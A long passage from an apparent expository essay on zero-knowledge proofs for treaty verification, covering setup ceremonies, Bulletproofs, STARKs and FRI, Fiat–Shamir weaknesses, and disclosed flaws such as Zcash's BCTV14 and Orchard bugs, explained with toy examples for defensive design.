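A treaty ceremony could be simpler than most of these, because the governments that need to trust the string can all take part. An annex to the treaty would fix the curve, the length of the string, the update rule and the three checks. Each delegation would write its own program from that text, buy its own computer and generate its own secret, a 255-bit number that could come from 99 rolls of a die.

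The delegations then take turns checking the string they receive, updating it, and publishing the new string with its proof. Afterwards, each delegation rechecks the whole record on its own equipment and keeps a copy, and the treaty lists the hash of the final string. The delegations can hand each other discs instead of using a coordinator. The Sprout participants also used discs, to move data to and from computers that were never connected to a network. Each delegation can take its turn at home, which avoids computing a secret in a building that the host may have bugged.

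If B has erased its own number, B knows that A cannot know $\tau$, without having to inspect A's computer, read A's code or trust A's promise to delete anything. A can reason in the same way about B. The ceremony also gives all the parties one string, so a prover can convince 29 other states with a single proof instead of a separate proof for each verifier's own string.

A prover that checks the public parameters keeps its data secret even if every participant in the ceremony was malicious. Bowe, Gabizon and Green built this guarantee into the protocol that Zcash used (*A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*, 2017). *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a proposal for proving that a person wrote a text, warns that whoever distributes the parameters could break the proofs' secrecy by tampering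 with them. A state can guard against this by hashing its own copy and comparing the result with the hash in the treaty.

The computing time is modest if the circuit is small. At RISC Zero's 25 minutes each, thirty delegations would need twelve and a half hours for the second phase, plus time for checking. A first phase as large as the Perpetual one, at 24 hours each, would take a month. The states could skip some of this work by adding their own contributions to the Perpetual string, but they would have to use its elliptic curve, BN254. Zcash moved to a different curve, BLS12-381, because it was stronger, and a string made for one curve cannot be used on another. For a treaty meant to last decades, I expect the parties to create a new string on the stronger curve.

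### When a delegation cannot trust its own computer

If A's intelligence service has tampered with B's computer, A knows both secrets and can forge proofs, while the ceremony still looks valid to B. In a bilateral treaty there is no third contribution to protect B. B can therefore rely on the rule that one honest participant is enough only if its own equipment is sound.

Ordinary software can fail to erase a secret even without sabotage. Bottinelli notes that compilers sometimes remove the instruction to overwrite a secret, because the program never reads that memory again. Smashing the computer solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the random number generator was predictable from the start, as with Dual EC, because A could then work out B's secret without touching the machine.

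Keeping the computer off every network is not enough either, because B must publish its Schnorr proof, and the random $k$ in that proof can serve as a subliminal channel like the one Simmons found in signatures. In the toy proof, the answer was $z = 5$ and the challenge $v = 6$. Anyone who knows that $k$ was 4 can compute

$$r = \frac{z - k}{v} = \frac{5 - 4}{6} = 2 \pmod{11},$$

which is the contributor's secret. A tampered program that chose $k$ by a rule known to A would therefore write B's secret into the official record, where no honest check would notice it. B can roll dice for $k$ as well, run a second, independently written program on the same rolls, and compare the outputs digit by digit. The drawback is that a second computer now holds the secret.

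B can also contribute several times, each time on a different machine with its own program, supplier and building. A would then have to compromise every machine. If A has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one, its chance of compromising all four of four machines is 1 in 10,000. But independence is hard to achieve inside one government. If there is a 1% chance that A has a spy in the office that prepares all the machines, the risk stays above 1% however many machines B uses. Contributions from a neutral state would reduce the risk more than a fifth machine from the same office.

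### Many volunteers, few programs

Two governments might prefer to adopt a string from a huge public ceremony, because it seems very unlikely that all the contributors conspired. Ethereum's ceremony ran for 208 days in 2023 and received 141,416 contributions. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) does not claim that this many people took part, and it found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by single entities. Repeat contributions do no harm, but they make the total a poor measure of how many independent participants there were.

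Software reduces the number further. Contributors could use an official web page or choose among several independent programs, and the organisers invited 14 special contributions with unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a tower for rolling dice and the movements of a cat. According to the documentation of *go kzg ceremony client*, all three used that program. Of the seven command-line programs that the Ethereum Foundation lists, four rely on the same library for their elliptic-curve arithmetic. An attacker would thus have needed to subvert perhaps ten pieces of software rather than 141,416 people. That would still be difficult, especially as auditors examined parts of the system, and there is no sign that anyone did it. But it would be an ordinary project for a large intelligence agency, and a government that did not take part in the ceremony cannot rule it out.

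Sprout had the same weakness on a smaller scale. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, a talk about the ceremony, one participant said they had all started their computers from copies of the same DVD. The six contributors were in effect one party, because there was "one piece of software that we all ran".

Thirty delegations might contribute to a ceremony using only three programs between them, because small states without cryptographers would be tempted to borrow a program from a powerful ally. A state that borrows its program trusts the lender with its secret. Writing a program is not very hard, since volunteers wrote about ten for the Ethereum ceremony in various programming languages. A treaty secretariat could publish test cases for each state to check its own code against, without supplying the code.

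### States that join later

Suppose A, B and C founded the treaty as allies, kept their numbers and know that $\tau = 8$. State D joins ten years later. The transcript looks flawless, and D cannot determine from it whether the founders colluded.

An updatable string lets D settle the matter by adding a secret of its own. D picks 3 and turns (2, 3, 6) into (2, 4, 16), whose hidden point is $8 \cdot 3 = 24$, or 2 modulo 11. The founders know the 8 but not the 3, so they can no longer forge proofs. Honest founders have no security reason to refuse, because D's proof shows that their own secrets are still factors of the new $\tau$. The treaty should give every new member the right to update the string, so that accession does not require renegotiating the cryptography.

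The Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony opened in 2019, and PSE counted 85 contributors by January 2025. A project that doubts the reference string can add its own contribution and build on the result. The trading platform Loopring branched off after the 11th contribution and the payment mixer Tornado Cash after the 30th.

Accession is more awkward with Groth16 than with a universal string. A state D that joins later has to contribute to both phases, and its update to the first phase invalidates the second. All the founders would then have to repeat the second phase if they wanted to go on trusting only themselves. With a universal string, D adds its contribution and the others only have to check it. A treaty that expects new members, or frequent changes to its checking program, therefore has good reason to accept the longer proofs of a universal system.

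In *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation*, Hassan and Rouhani (2026) propose making a new common reference string at regular intervals with a changing group of participants. They simulated ceremonies with six and twelve participants, some of whom dropped out or sent invalid updates. Every ceremony finished, on average in less than five minutes, though the strings were short and all the participants ran on one machine. If everyone in one round colludes, the damage ends when the next string replaces theirs. For a treaty, updating the old string seems better, because a new one discards the honest contributions already in the old one.

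Neither method repairs the past, so D should ask the founders to prove again, under the new string, whichever old declarations still matter.

Some audiences, such as the public or a court examining a ten-year-old proof, can never take part in the ceremony, so they have to trust that at least one participant was honest. This is easy to believe when the participants are two enemies, but harder when all of them would gain from the same lie, as nuclear powers might when they report to states without nuclear weapons. The Sprout organisers tried to answer such doubts by choosing people with different interests, including Edward Snowden. A treaty could likewise reserve places for non-members and its own critics, although outsiders would still have to trust at least one participant.

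## Proof systems that need no secret setup

A transparent setup generates every parameter from public randomness and leaves no secret to destroy, so anyone can repeat it years later. A court or a citizen therefore does not have to trust any ceremony participants. The proofs are longer than those that use a trusted setup, and their security still depends on some assumptions, mostly about hash functions.

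### Bulletproofs for a missile count

Pedersen commitments already have a transparent setup if $g$ and $h$ both come from a hash. Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and five colleagues published in 2018, use a longer list of hashed group elements to prove that committed numbers lie in a given range.

A state with 1,000 silos can commit to each entry separately and prove that every entry is 0 or 1. It then multiplies the commitments to get a commitment to the total, and shows that the total is at most 500 by proving that 500 minus the total lies between 0 and 65,535. A total of 501 would give $-1$, which in this arithmetic is a number far above 65,535.

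A range proof covering $N$ bits contains $2\log_2 N + 9$ elements of 32 bytes each, and its setup gives nobody a trapdoor. The 1,000 entries, padded to 1,024 bits, need 29 elements, or 928 bytes. The total, at 16 bits, needs 17 elements, or 544 bytes. The whole proof fits in 1.5 kilobytes, not counting the commitments.

The time needed to check a Bulletproofs proof grows in proportion to the size of the statement, so checking is practical for statements about silos but impractical for an AI training run. Bulletproofs also depend on discrete logarithms, so they are not post-quantum, meaning they are not believed to resist attack by large quantum computers.

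### Turning a declaration into a table

STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge) use hash functions instead of discrete logarithms. Most rely on FRI, a test that Eli Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov, Yinon Horesh and Michael Riabzev published in 2018. FRI checks whether a long table of values comes from a low-degree polynomial.

Take the three silos from the KZG example, where $\phi(x) = (x-2)^2$ gives 1, 0 and 1 at the points 1, 2 and 3. This time the prover works modulo 41 and evaluates $\phi$ at eight other positions:

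| Position | 4 | 37 | 5 | 36 | 12 | 29 | 15 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 36 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 32 | 5 | 2 |

The prover puts these values in a Merkle tree and sends the root. To show that every entry is 0 or 1, it also commits to a table of the quotient

$$h(x) = \frac{\phi(x)^2 - \phi(x)}{(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)} = x - 2.$$

The verifier picks a position, say 4, and asks the prover to open both tables there. It sees $\phi = 4$ and $h = 2$, and confirms that $4^2 - 4 = 2 \cdot (3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1)$.

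Suppose the state tries to hide a full silo by giving another silo the value $-1$, so that the two cancel in the total. The numerator is then 2 at that silo instead of 0, so no polynomial $h$ exists. The prover can still fill in the second table by dividing at each of the eight positions, and the equation will hold at all of them. But the resulting values do not lie on any polynomial of the permitted degree, and FRI can detect this.

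A zkVM works the same way with a much larger table, which records the machine's memory and registers at every step of the program. Its equations require each row to follow from the row before. The prover mixes in enough random values that the opened entries reveal nothing about the private data.

### Testing the degree by folding

The prover splits $\phi$ into its even and odd powers:

$$\phi(x) = (x^2 + 4) + x \cdot (-4).$$

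Once the verifier has the Merkle root, it sends a random number $\alpha$. The prover uses $\alpha$ to combine the two parts into a new polynomial in $y = x^2$. With $\alpha = 3$ this is $(y + 4) + 3 \cdot (-4) = y - 8$, which has half the original degree. The table is also half as long, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. The prover also commits to this new table.

The verifier checks the fold by opening a pair of opposite positions in the old table, such as 4 and 37 (which is $-4$ modulo 41). From their values, 4 and 36, it computes

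$$\frac{4 + 36}{2} + 3 \cdot \frac{4 - 36}{2 \cdot 4} = 20 - 12 = 8,$$

which matches the new table's value at $y = 16$. A second fold with $\alpha = 5$ leaves the constant 38, and the prover simply sends it.

If a table is far from every low-degree polynomial, the prover can reach a constant only by falsifying many entries along the way. The verifier therefore follows several randomly chosen pairs, called queries, through all the folds. A table of a million entries takes up to twenty folds, and one query needs about 200 Merkle hashes, or 6.4 kilobytes. Sixty-four queries would take about 400 kilobytes. Real systems reduce this by folding more than two values at a time and sharing parts of the Merkle paths, but proof size still grows with the number of queries.

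### What transparency costs

The aggregate proof in the AI training design is about a thousand times as long as a Groth16 proof, but still smaller than many photographs. Peigné and colleagues expect an auditor's laptop to check it in milliseconds.

| | Groth16 | Bulletproofs | STARK with FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret to destroy | Yes, for each circuit | None | None |
| Proof size | About 200 bytes | About 1.5 KB for 1,000 silos | About 200 KB |
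| Checking time | Milliseconds | Grows with the statement | Milliseconds |
| Prover's main work | Elliptic-curve arithmetic | Elliptic-curve arithmetic | Hashing and arithmetic on small numbers |

STARKs have a clear advantage in proving large computations. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of a model with 405 billion parameters takes $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ constraints (elementary equations) and about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors. The largest string from the Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony has 268 million powers, roughly 100,000 times too few for a single Groth16 circuit of that size. A STARK prover can split the work into segments, prove them in parallel, and then prove that it checked all the segment proofs. This last step, called recursion, keeps the final proof near 200 kilobytes.

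### When a wrapper brings the ceremony back

Blockchains charge by size, so many zkVMs publish only a Groth16 wrapper, a short proof that the STARK proof passed its check. RISC Zero, the reference zkVM for Peigné and colleagues, does this, so it needed a setup ceremony, which had 238 contributors.

A verifier who sees only the wrapper depends on that ceremony as much as if there were no STARK inside, because someone who knew the Groth16 secret could forge the wrapper without an inner proof. A treaty can avoid this dependence by requiring the prover to hand over the STARK proof itself.

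Dropping the Groth16 wrapper can expose private inputs, because some zkVMs do not hide them in their inner proofs and rely on the wrapper to do so. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements* (2025) notes that people sometimes call proof systems "ZK" when the systems only verify computations. Peigné and colleagues intend their inner proofs to be zero-knowledge, but do not claim that the protection reaches the usual 128-bit standard. Before dropping the wrapper, a state should confirm that the inner proof masks its data. If it does not, the prover could wrap the proof using a reference string that the verifier generated and the prover checked, which needs no joint ceremony.

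### Old and young hash functions

A prover that broke the hash function could change its answers after seeing the queries, so the choice of hash function matters more in a STARK than any other parameter.

SHA-256 dates from 2001, and cryptanalysts have attacked it ever since without breaking the full function. It mixes single bits, which is very fast on ordinary chips but inefficient in proof systems, because proof systems work with numbers modulo a prime. Poseidon, first published in 2019, repeatedly raises such numbers to the fifth power and multiplies them by a fixed matrix. Peigné and colleagues estimate that one use of Poseidon inside a proof takes about 75 constraints, against 7,500 for SHA-256. Cryptographers call hash functions like Poseidon "zk-friendly".

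Poseidon's simple structure reduces the computation needed to prove a hash, but it also gives attackers a compact system of polynomial equations to solve. Its designers rely on using enough rounds to make the equations intractable. In 2020 Nathan Keller and Asaf Rosemarin showed that a badly chosen matrix can let a large family of inputs pass through the middle rounds with very little mixing. The Ethereum Foundation has since offered bounties for breaking versions with fewer rounds, and by 2025 researchers had broken several of these, though not the full function. Such results are normal for a young design, but SHA-256 has withstood nearly two more decades of cryptanalysis. Because the choice of matrix affects security, the parties should also treat Poseidon's constants as public parameters and derive them by an agreed procedure.

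Two rivals could use SHA-256 or SHA-3 throughout if they accepted more proving work. The Merkle paths make up less than 0.1% of the proving work in the training design, so a hundredfold increase in that part would not by itself be serious. Hashing the data at the end of each path would add more. A row of 16,384 two-byte numbers fills 512 SHA-256 blocks, which take 3.8 million constraints, compared with 1.5 million for the arithmetic on that row. Each check opens a row and a column, so the total proving work might rise about sixfold. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a realistic mix of audits would cost 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Six times that is 2%, which seems tolerable for a hash function that both sides trust. However, the zkVM's internal tables would need the same hash, so recursion would also take more computation.

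### How many queries are enough

The verifier's chance of catching a false table with each query depends on how far the table is from every permitted one. Tables of values from low-degree polynomials form Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers also use to correct errors on discs and in radio signals. The rate $\rho$ is the share of the table that carries information, so at $\rho = 1/4$ the table is four times as long as the data requires.

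Folding combines two tables using a random $\alpha$, which creates a risk that two bad tables combine into a good one. A proximity gap is a theorem that this rarely happens. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes it roughly as the claim that if enough combinations $f + z \cdot g$ are close to the code, then $f$ and $g$ are close to it too.

For years mathematicians could prove this only up to a certain distance, the Johnson radius, at which a false table survives each query with probability of about $\sqrt{\rho}$. Many designers assumed that it held almost up to the theoretical maximum, called capacity, where the survival probability is only $\rho$. At $\rho = 1/4$ the difference is

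$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{128} = 2^{-128} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{64} = 2^{-128}.$$

The proven bound calls for 128 queries and the conjecture for only 64, so relying on the conjecture halved the length of the proof.

In November 2025, the strongest forms of the conjecture turned out to be false. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved versions underlying FRI and three of its successors. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, counted six related papers that appeared within about a week, three of which refuted the conjecture.

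The practical damage was small. Mohnblatt estimates that moving to the nearest settings not known to be unsafe makes proofs at most 2–3% longer. If that increase reflects extra queries, a system designed for 128 bits of security (a soundness error of $2^{-128}$) had about 124 or 125 without the repair. Zero Knowledge, a podcast on the field, described the results as slightly degrading conjectural security. The gap between conjectured and proven security had always been much larger than this loss. With 64 queries at $\rho = 1/4$, the proven figure was only 64 bits, although no known attack reduced security to near that level.

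Developers responded by aiming for provable security levels. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM teams that want to prove Ethereum's computations to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes. By the end of 2026 it wanted 128 bits and proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. A shared tool called soundcalc estimates each system's security, so that teams cannot each choose a formula that makes their own system look more secure. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) added detailed requirements for a document explaining how each system's proofs fit together.

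The Ethereum Foundation had announced a million-dollar Proximity Prize for these questions, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) set out what remained to be solved. In September, Jeronimo (2026) proved in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* that, for arithmetic modulo a prime, proximity gaps hold up to any fixed margin below capacity. According to *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026), this work extended a breakthrough by Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng. The result is consistent with the refutations, which concern settings closer to capacity than any fixed margin.

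But designers cannot simply return to 64 queries. Jeronimo's bound on the chance of an unlucky combination has the form $n^c/q$, where $n$ is the length of the table, $q$ is the number of possible values of $\alpha$, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the margin. If $c$ were 5 and the table had $2^{20}$ entries, $q$ would have to be about $2^{228}$ for 128-bit security, much larger than in the systems described here. The result also does not apply to every kind of arithmetic. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, report that other researchers have ruled out a general guarantee of this kind beyond the Johnson radius for some binary fields, which are popular because computers handle them quickly.

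More queries cannot reduce the risk of an unlucky $\alpha$. Even well inside the proven range, the standard bound on that risk is about $n/q$, the table size divided by the field size. The zkVM arithmetic in the training design uses a prime of about $2^{31}$, so the prover has to draw $\alpha$ from an extension field. A fourfold extension has about $2^{124}$ elements, which gives a bound of about $2^{-104}$ for a table of $2^{20}$ entries. A sixfold extension would leave ample room.

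Chiesa and colleagues found a more efficient remedy in November 2026. The verifier multiplies the entry at position $x$ in the second table by $\alpha + \beta x$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random, instead of multiplying the whole table by one random number. For a table of $2^{20}$ entries and $q = 2^{128}$, this lowers the bound from $2^{-108}$ to about $2^{-122}$, even close to the Johnson radius. In a small test protocol, it cut the prover's response from 80 to 68 kibibytes at the same security.

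The sensible choice for a treaty is to accept only proven settings. Mohnblatt estimates that this roughly doubles proof size and checking time but leaves proving time mostly unaffected.

### Letting a hash function ask the questions

In FRI, the verifier must send random numbers and positions after seeing each commitment. The Fiat–Shamir transform, also used in the ceremony's update proofs, here replaces these messages with hashes of the statement and everything the prover has sent so far. In the toy example, the prover would hash the first Merkle root to get $\alpha = 3$, commit to the folded table, hash again to get 5, and hash the whole record to learn which positions to open.

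Security proofs for this step usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a fresh random output for every new input. Real hash functions are short public programs. Researchers had known for decades that some contrived schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov brought the problem closer to practice by attacking a standard kind of proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer. For any hash function used to generate the verifier's questions, they could construct a program for which a prover can get a proof of a false output accepted. The program computes the hash function itself, so it can work out the verifier's question in advance and prepare values that satisfy it.

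They also showed how to take any program and any desired output, and build a second program that behaves identically on every input but allows a false proof that it produced the chosen output. If one state wrote the missile-counting program and rigged it this way, its rival could test the program on a million sample declarations, get the right answer each time, and still accept a forged proof.

The attack does not produce false proofs for an honestly written program, and it was not an attack on FRI. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but expected no practical breaks from it, because the situations were still "highly contrived". That judgement is reasonable for commercial users, who seldom run a program written by an enemy. Treaty parties might, so they should write the checking program jointly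 and keep it simple enough for both sides to read.

They could also draw a random string after fixing the program and include it in every Fiat–Shamir hash. The program's author would then not know in advance which hash function to target. This blocks the most practical version of the attack, though Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov describe less practical versions that work even if the program does not depend on the hash.

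The training design is exposed in a subtler way, because its public checking program reads a private specification that the developer wrote. The checker limits what a developer could hide there by rejecting any operation outside a fixed list, but a large enough neural network can still in principle compute a hash function. Nobody has shown such an attack on a STARK, but reviewers should consider it before a treaty relies on the design.

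### Retrying in private

Fiat–Shamir has a more ordinary weakness. A prover with a false table can hash it and check whether the resulting queries miss the false entries. If any query hits one, the prover can change one of its random masking values, which gives a new root and new queries, and try again. It repeats this until the queries miss, then sends the verifier only the successful attempt.

With a soundness error of $2^{-80}$, a cheat needs about $2^{80}$ attempts, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. The Bitcoin network computed about $10^{21}$ hashes a second in late 2025. Assume that each attempt costs a single hash, which favours the cheat, and that a state builds chips with one-thousandth of Bitcoin's capacity:

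| Soundness error | At $10^{18}$ hashes a second | At $10^{21}$ hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-64}$ | 18 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| $2^{-80}$ | 14 days | 20 minutes |
| $2^{-100}$ | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| $2^{-128}$ | 10 trillion years | 10 billion years |

With an error of $2^{-80}$, the smaller programme would on average produce one forged proof every fortnight. At 100 bits, only a very large, long-running programme has a realistic chance of forging one, and at 128 bits the search is infeasible. Many systems add a small puzzle that the prover must solve before each set of queries. A puzzle that takes a million hashes adds almost no work for an honest prover, but it raises the work needed to cheat from $2^{80}$ to $2^{100}$ hashes.

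The audit samples in the training design would be useless if a developer could retry in this way. They have a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing errors in 1% of a tensor, so a developer making $10^{18}$ attempts a second would get past them in about 100 seconds. Only the auditor's seed, which stays sealed until the record is frozen, prevents this. Peigné and colleagues calculate that reducing that chance to $2^{-128}$ would take 8,840 samples instead of 4,605.

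### Questions from a live inspector

The zkVM proof could use the same protection. The prover sends its first Merkle root to an inspector, who replies with a random $\alpha$ from dice or another physical source. They repeat this for each fold, and after the last commitment the inspector names the positions to open. This takes perhaps twenty short exchanges, which an ordinary secure line can carry.

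The prover now gets one attempt per session, and no amount of computing power lets it try different queries in private. Suppose a state sends a false proof every month for thirty years, or 360 proofs. Even if the error is as high as $2^{-40}$, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in three billion, and the first would almost certainly fail. At $\rho = 1/4$, that error requires 40 proven queries instead of 128, so the live version is also much shorter. It doesn't need the random-oracle assumption either, because no hash function chooses the questions. An attack like the one on GKR fails because the program cannot compute what the inspector's dice will show.

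The rules must not let a prover avoid questions it dislikes by hanging up and blaming the telephone line. Peigné and colleagues propose a suitable rule for their own audits, under which a missing or late answer counts as non-compliance and never leads to a new sample. A treaty could allow for genuine faults by requiring the prover to answer the same questions once the line is restored.

The inspector could also choose questions that expose private data, and the secrecy argument for the training design depends on the verifier choosing its questions honestly. To prevent this, the question can combine random strings from both sides, like a jointly generated seed for public parameters. The inspector commits to its string first and opens it after the prover has replied with its own. The prover should also refuse to open more positions than its masking covers.

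A recording of the session gives outsiders little assurance, because the prover and the inspector could have agreed on the questions beforehand. The prover could then have falsified its tables everywhere except at the positions it would have to open, and the recording would look the same as an honest one. As with a proof under the verifier's own string, this does little harm in a bilateral treaty.

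With thirty parties, every delegation could contribute to each question, so none would have to trust the others. The public still could not take part, so the prover can use Fiat–Shamir to turn the same tables into a second proof for them, with at least 128 bits of security. The rival government does not have to rely on this second proof, and the proving program can reuse most of the work from the first.

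## Accidental flaws that work like back doors

A transparent setup creates no secret, but a mistake can still break the proof system. The mistake may be in the published parameters, in the verification key (the public numbers a verifier uses to check proofs for one particular program) or in the program itself. Anyone who notices it may be able to prove false statements. If only one state notices, it has the same power as the holder of a trapdoor.

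Outsiders usually can't tell such a mistake from sabotage, because a competent saboteur would choose a flaw that looks like a mistake. A shared counter exposed the raw Dual EC output in Juniper's code, and nobody outside the company can say for certain that this was an accident. Treaty parties may never find out whom to blame for a flaw, so they will have to repair it and recheck old declarations without waiting for an answer.

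### Superfluous numbers in Zcash's parameters

Zcash's Sprout ceremony in 2016 produced parameters for the BCTV14 proof system. The participants took great care to destroy their secrets, but the published parameters included elements that should have been left out, and these made it possible to forge a proof without the secrets.

In BCTV14, part of the verifier's check depends on the public statement. In the exponents, the verifier multiplies the public number $x$ by a hidden constant $u$ and adds a number $a$ supplied by the prover. The rest of the proof fixes the required value of $xu + a$. To keep the prover from using $a$ to tamper with the public part, the prover must also supply $a' = \alpha a$, where $\alpha$ is another secret. A prover can compute $a'$ only by combining published elements that already include the factor $\alpha$. The scheme needed such elements only for the private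 inputs, but BCTV14 also published one for the public input, $g^{\alpha u}$.

Suppose a state has 501 full silos. It makes an honest proof that the total is 501 and keeps it secret. Then it changes the public number to 500, adds $u$ to $a$ and adds $\alpha u$ to $a'$. The sum is unchanged and $a'$ is still $\alpha$ times $a$, so the verifier accepts a total of 500.

In the toy system of powers of 2 modulo 23, let $u = 3$ and $\alpha = 4$. The parameters contain $2^3 = 8$ and the superfluous $2^{12} = 2$. If the honest proof has $a = 5$, it contains $2^5 = 9$ and $2^{20} = 6$. Without knowing either secret, the forger can multiply 9 by 8 and 6 by 2 to get 3 and 12, which are $2^8$ and $2^{10}$. Both checks hold, because $501 \cdot 3 + 5 = 500 \cdot 3 + 8$ and $4 \cdot 8$ is 10 modulo 11.

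Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the Zcash company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). The scheme had by then been public for about four years. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) traces the flaw to elements that the older Pinocchio system had left out. *The infinite inflation glitch*, an account of the episode on a research forum, attributes the flaw to the lack of a full security proof. It adds that neither the prover nor the verifier used the dangerous elements, and that some software was safe because it omitted them.

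The company told only four people at first. It took the ceremony transcript, which contained the extra elements, off the internet and said that someone had deleted it by accident. On 28 October 2018, after the network had been exposed for two years, a planned upgrade replaced BCTV14 with Groth16, using a new ceremony. The company disclosed the flaw in February 2019. Sophos (2019) quotes Andrew Miller, a board member of the Zcash Foundation, saying that the risk would have been much higher if the organisers had distributed the transcript better. A treaty ceremony in which every delegation keeps the full record would carry that higher risk. The record is still worth keeping, but before the ceremony starts the parties should obtain a security proof for the exact list of published elements and remove any element that nobody can justify.

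The company saw no sign of counterfeiting and thought that very few people had the expertise to do it, but conceded to Hackett that it could not be certain, because a forged proof looks like any other. The only independent evidence came from counting the coins that entered and left the hidden pool. A reply in the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains that if 100 coins have gone in and someone tries to take out 101, counterfeiting must have occurred. If a thief takes out only 50 forged coins, nobody can tell until the honest owners try to withdraw theirs.

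### Setups that nobody finished

The first known thefts through broken zero-knowledge proofs on live systems required much less expertise. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two blockchain applications that used Groth16 and had skipped the last step of the setup. Their software starts the second phase with placeholder values that make the secrets $\gamma$ and $\delta$ equal and publicly known. The first contribution is supposed to change $\delta$, but nobody made one, so anyone could satisfy the verifier's equation for any statement using only the public verification key.

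In 2026 an attacker emptied one of these applications, Veil Cash, with 29 false withdrawals worth about $5,000 in total. Within days, people drained about $1.4 million from the other, FOOM Cash. Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, presented this as a copycat attack. zkSecurity says that friendly hackers, one of them on its own team, took the money to keep it from thieves. zkSecurity is in a better position to know, so its account is probably right. But the proofs could not have shown which account was right, since a rescuer and a thief would submit the same forgeries.

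A delegation could catch this error in seconds by comparing two entries in the key. It could also catch the error by confirming that its own contribution went into the final key, which is a better habit because it catches other omissions too. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, because clients often leave deployment out of an audit's scope. Treaty auditors should therefore examine the key on the inspectors' computers, as well as the design and the source code.

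### Equations that permit too much

Zcash's newer Orchard pool uses a proof system with no trusted setup, but had a counterfeiting flaw from May 2022 until June 2026. The transaction circuit was missing a constraint, so a prover could use false inputs in one multiplication and still pass the check.

Taylor Hornby, a security engineer whom Shielded Labs had hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby wrote a working exploit and ran it on a private test network. Developers had repaired the live network by 2 June. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, partly because it had escaped years of expert scrutiny, but they say that cryptography alone cannot rule this out.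 The argument from expert scrutiny is weaker for a treaty, since a rival's intelligence agency can also hire experts and would not report what they found.

Flaws of this kind are hard to find by testing because honest runs look perfect. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, give an example from the zkVM OpenVM. Some instructions contain a 12-bit number, and the machine encodes $-1$ as 4,095. OpenVM's equations split this number into two parts:

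$$4{,}095 = 255 + 15 \cdot 256.$$

The upper part of a twelve-bit number can be at most 15, but OpenVM's developers had forgotten to enforce that limit. A dishonest prover could use 31 instead, and 8,191 would satisfy the equations in place of 4,095. The proof would then pass verification even though the run used a different number from the one in the program. An honest prover always uses 15, so tests with honest data would not reveal the flaw.

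Wen and colleagues built a tool that alters the prover's intermediate values at such corner cases and checks whether they still satisfy the equations. They ran it on six leading zkVMs and found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Some bugs only make an honest prover fail, but that also matters in a treaty, because a state that cannot produce a proof will look guilty. The tool missed 12 of 37 known bugs in a benchmark, so finding no bugs with it would not be strong evidence that a zkVM is safe.

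When a flaw comes to light, states can repair the system and require each party to prove its old declarations again from the same Merkle roots. If the roots are still binding, a state that lied will be unable to, and the parties will learn whether anyone abused the flaw. This works only if the treaty obliges every state to keep the data behind its commitments. Zcash can't do the same because it has no list of owners to summon, although Shielded Labs has proposed moving all Orchard coins to a new pool and counting them as they leave the old one.

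### The forged improvement on Google's proof

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced two efficient quantum circuits (lists of operations for a quantum computer) for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. Google kept the circuits secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, so that others could verify Google's figures without seeing the attack.

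The proof covered a run of a simulator, an ordinary program that took the secret circuit as private input. The simulator tried the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped if any answer was wrong. It also counted the circuit's operations, its qubits (quantum bits) and its Toffoli gates, a kind of operation that is resource-intensive on quantum hardware. A zkVM called SP1 proved that the simulator had run correctly, and a Groth16 wrapper shortened the proof.

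In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of its own with better figures:

| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
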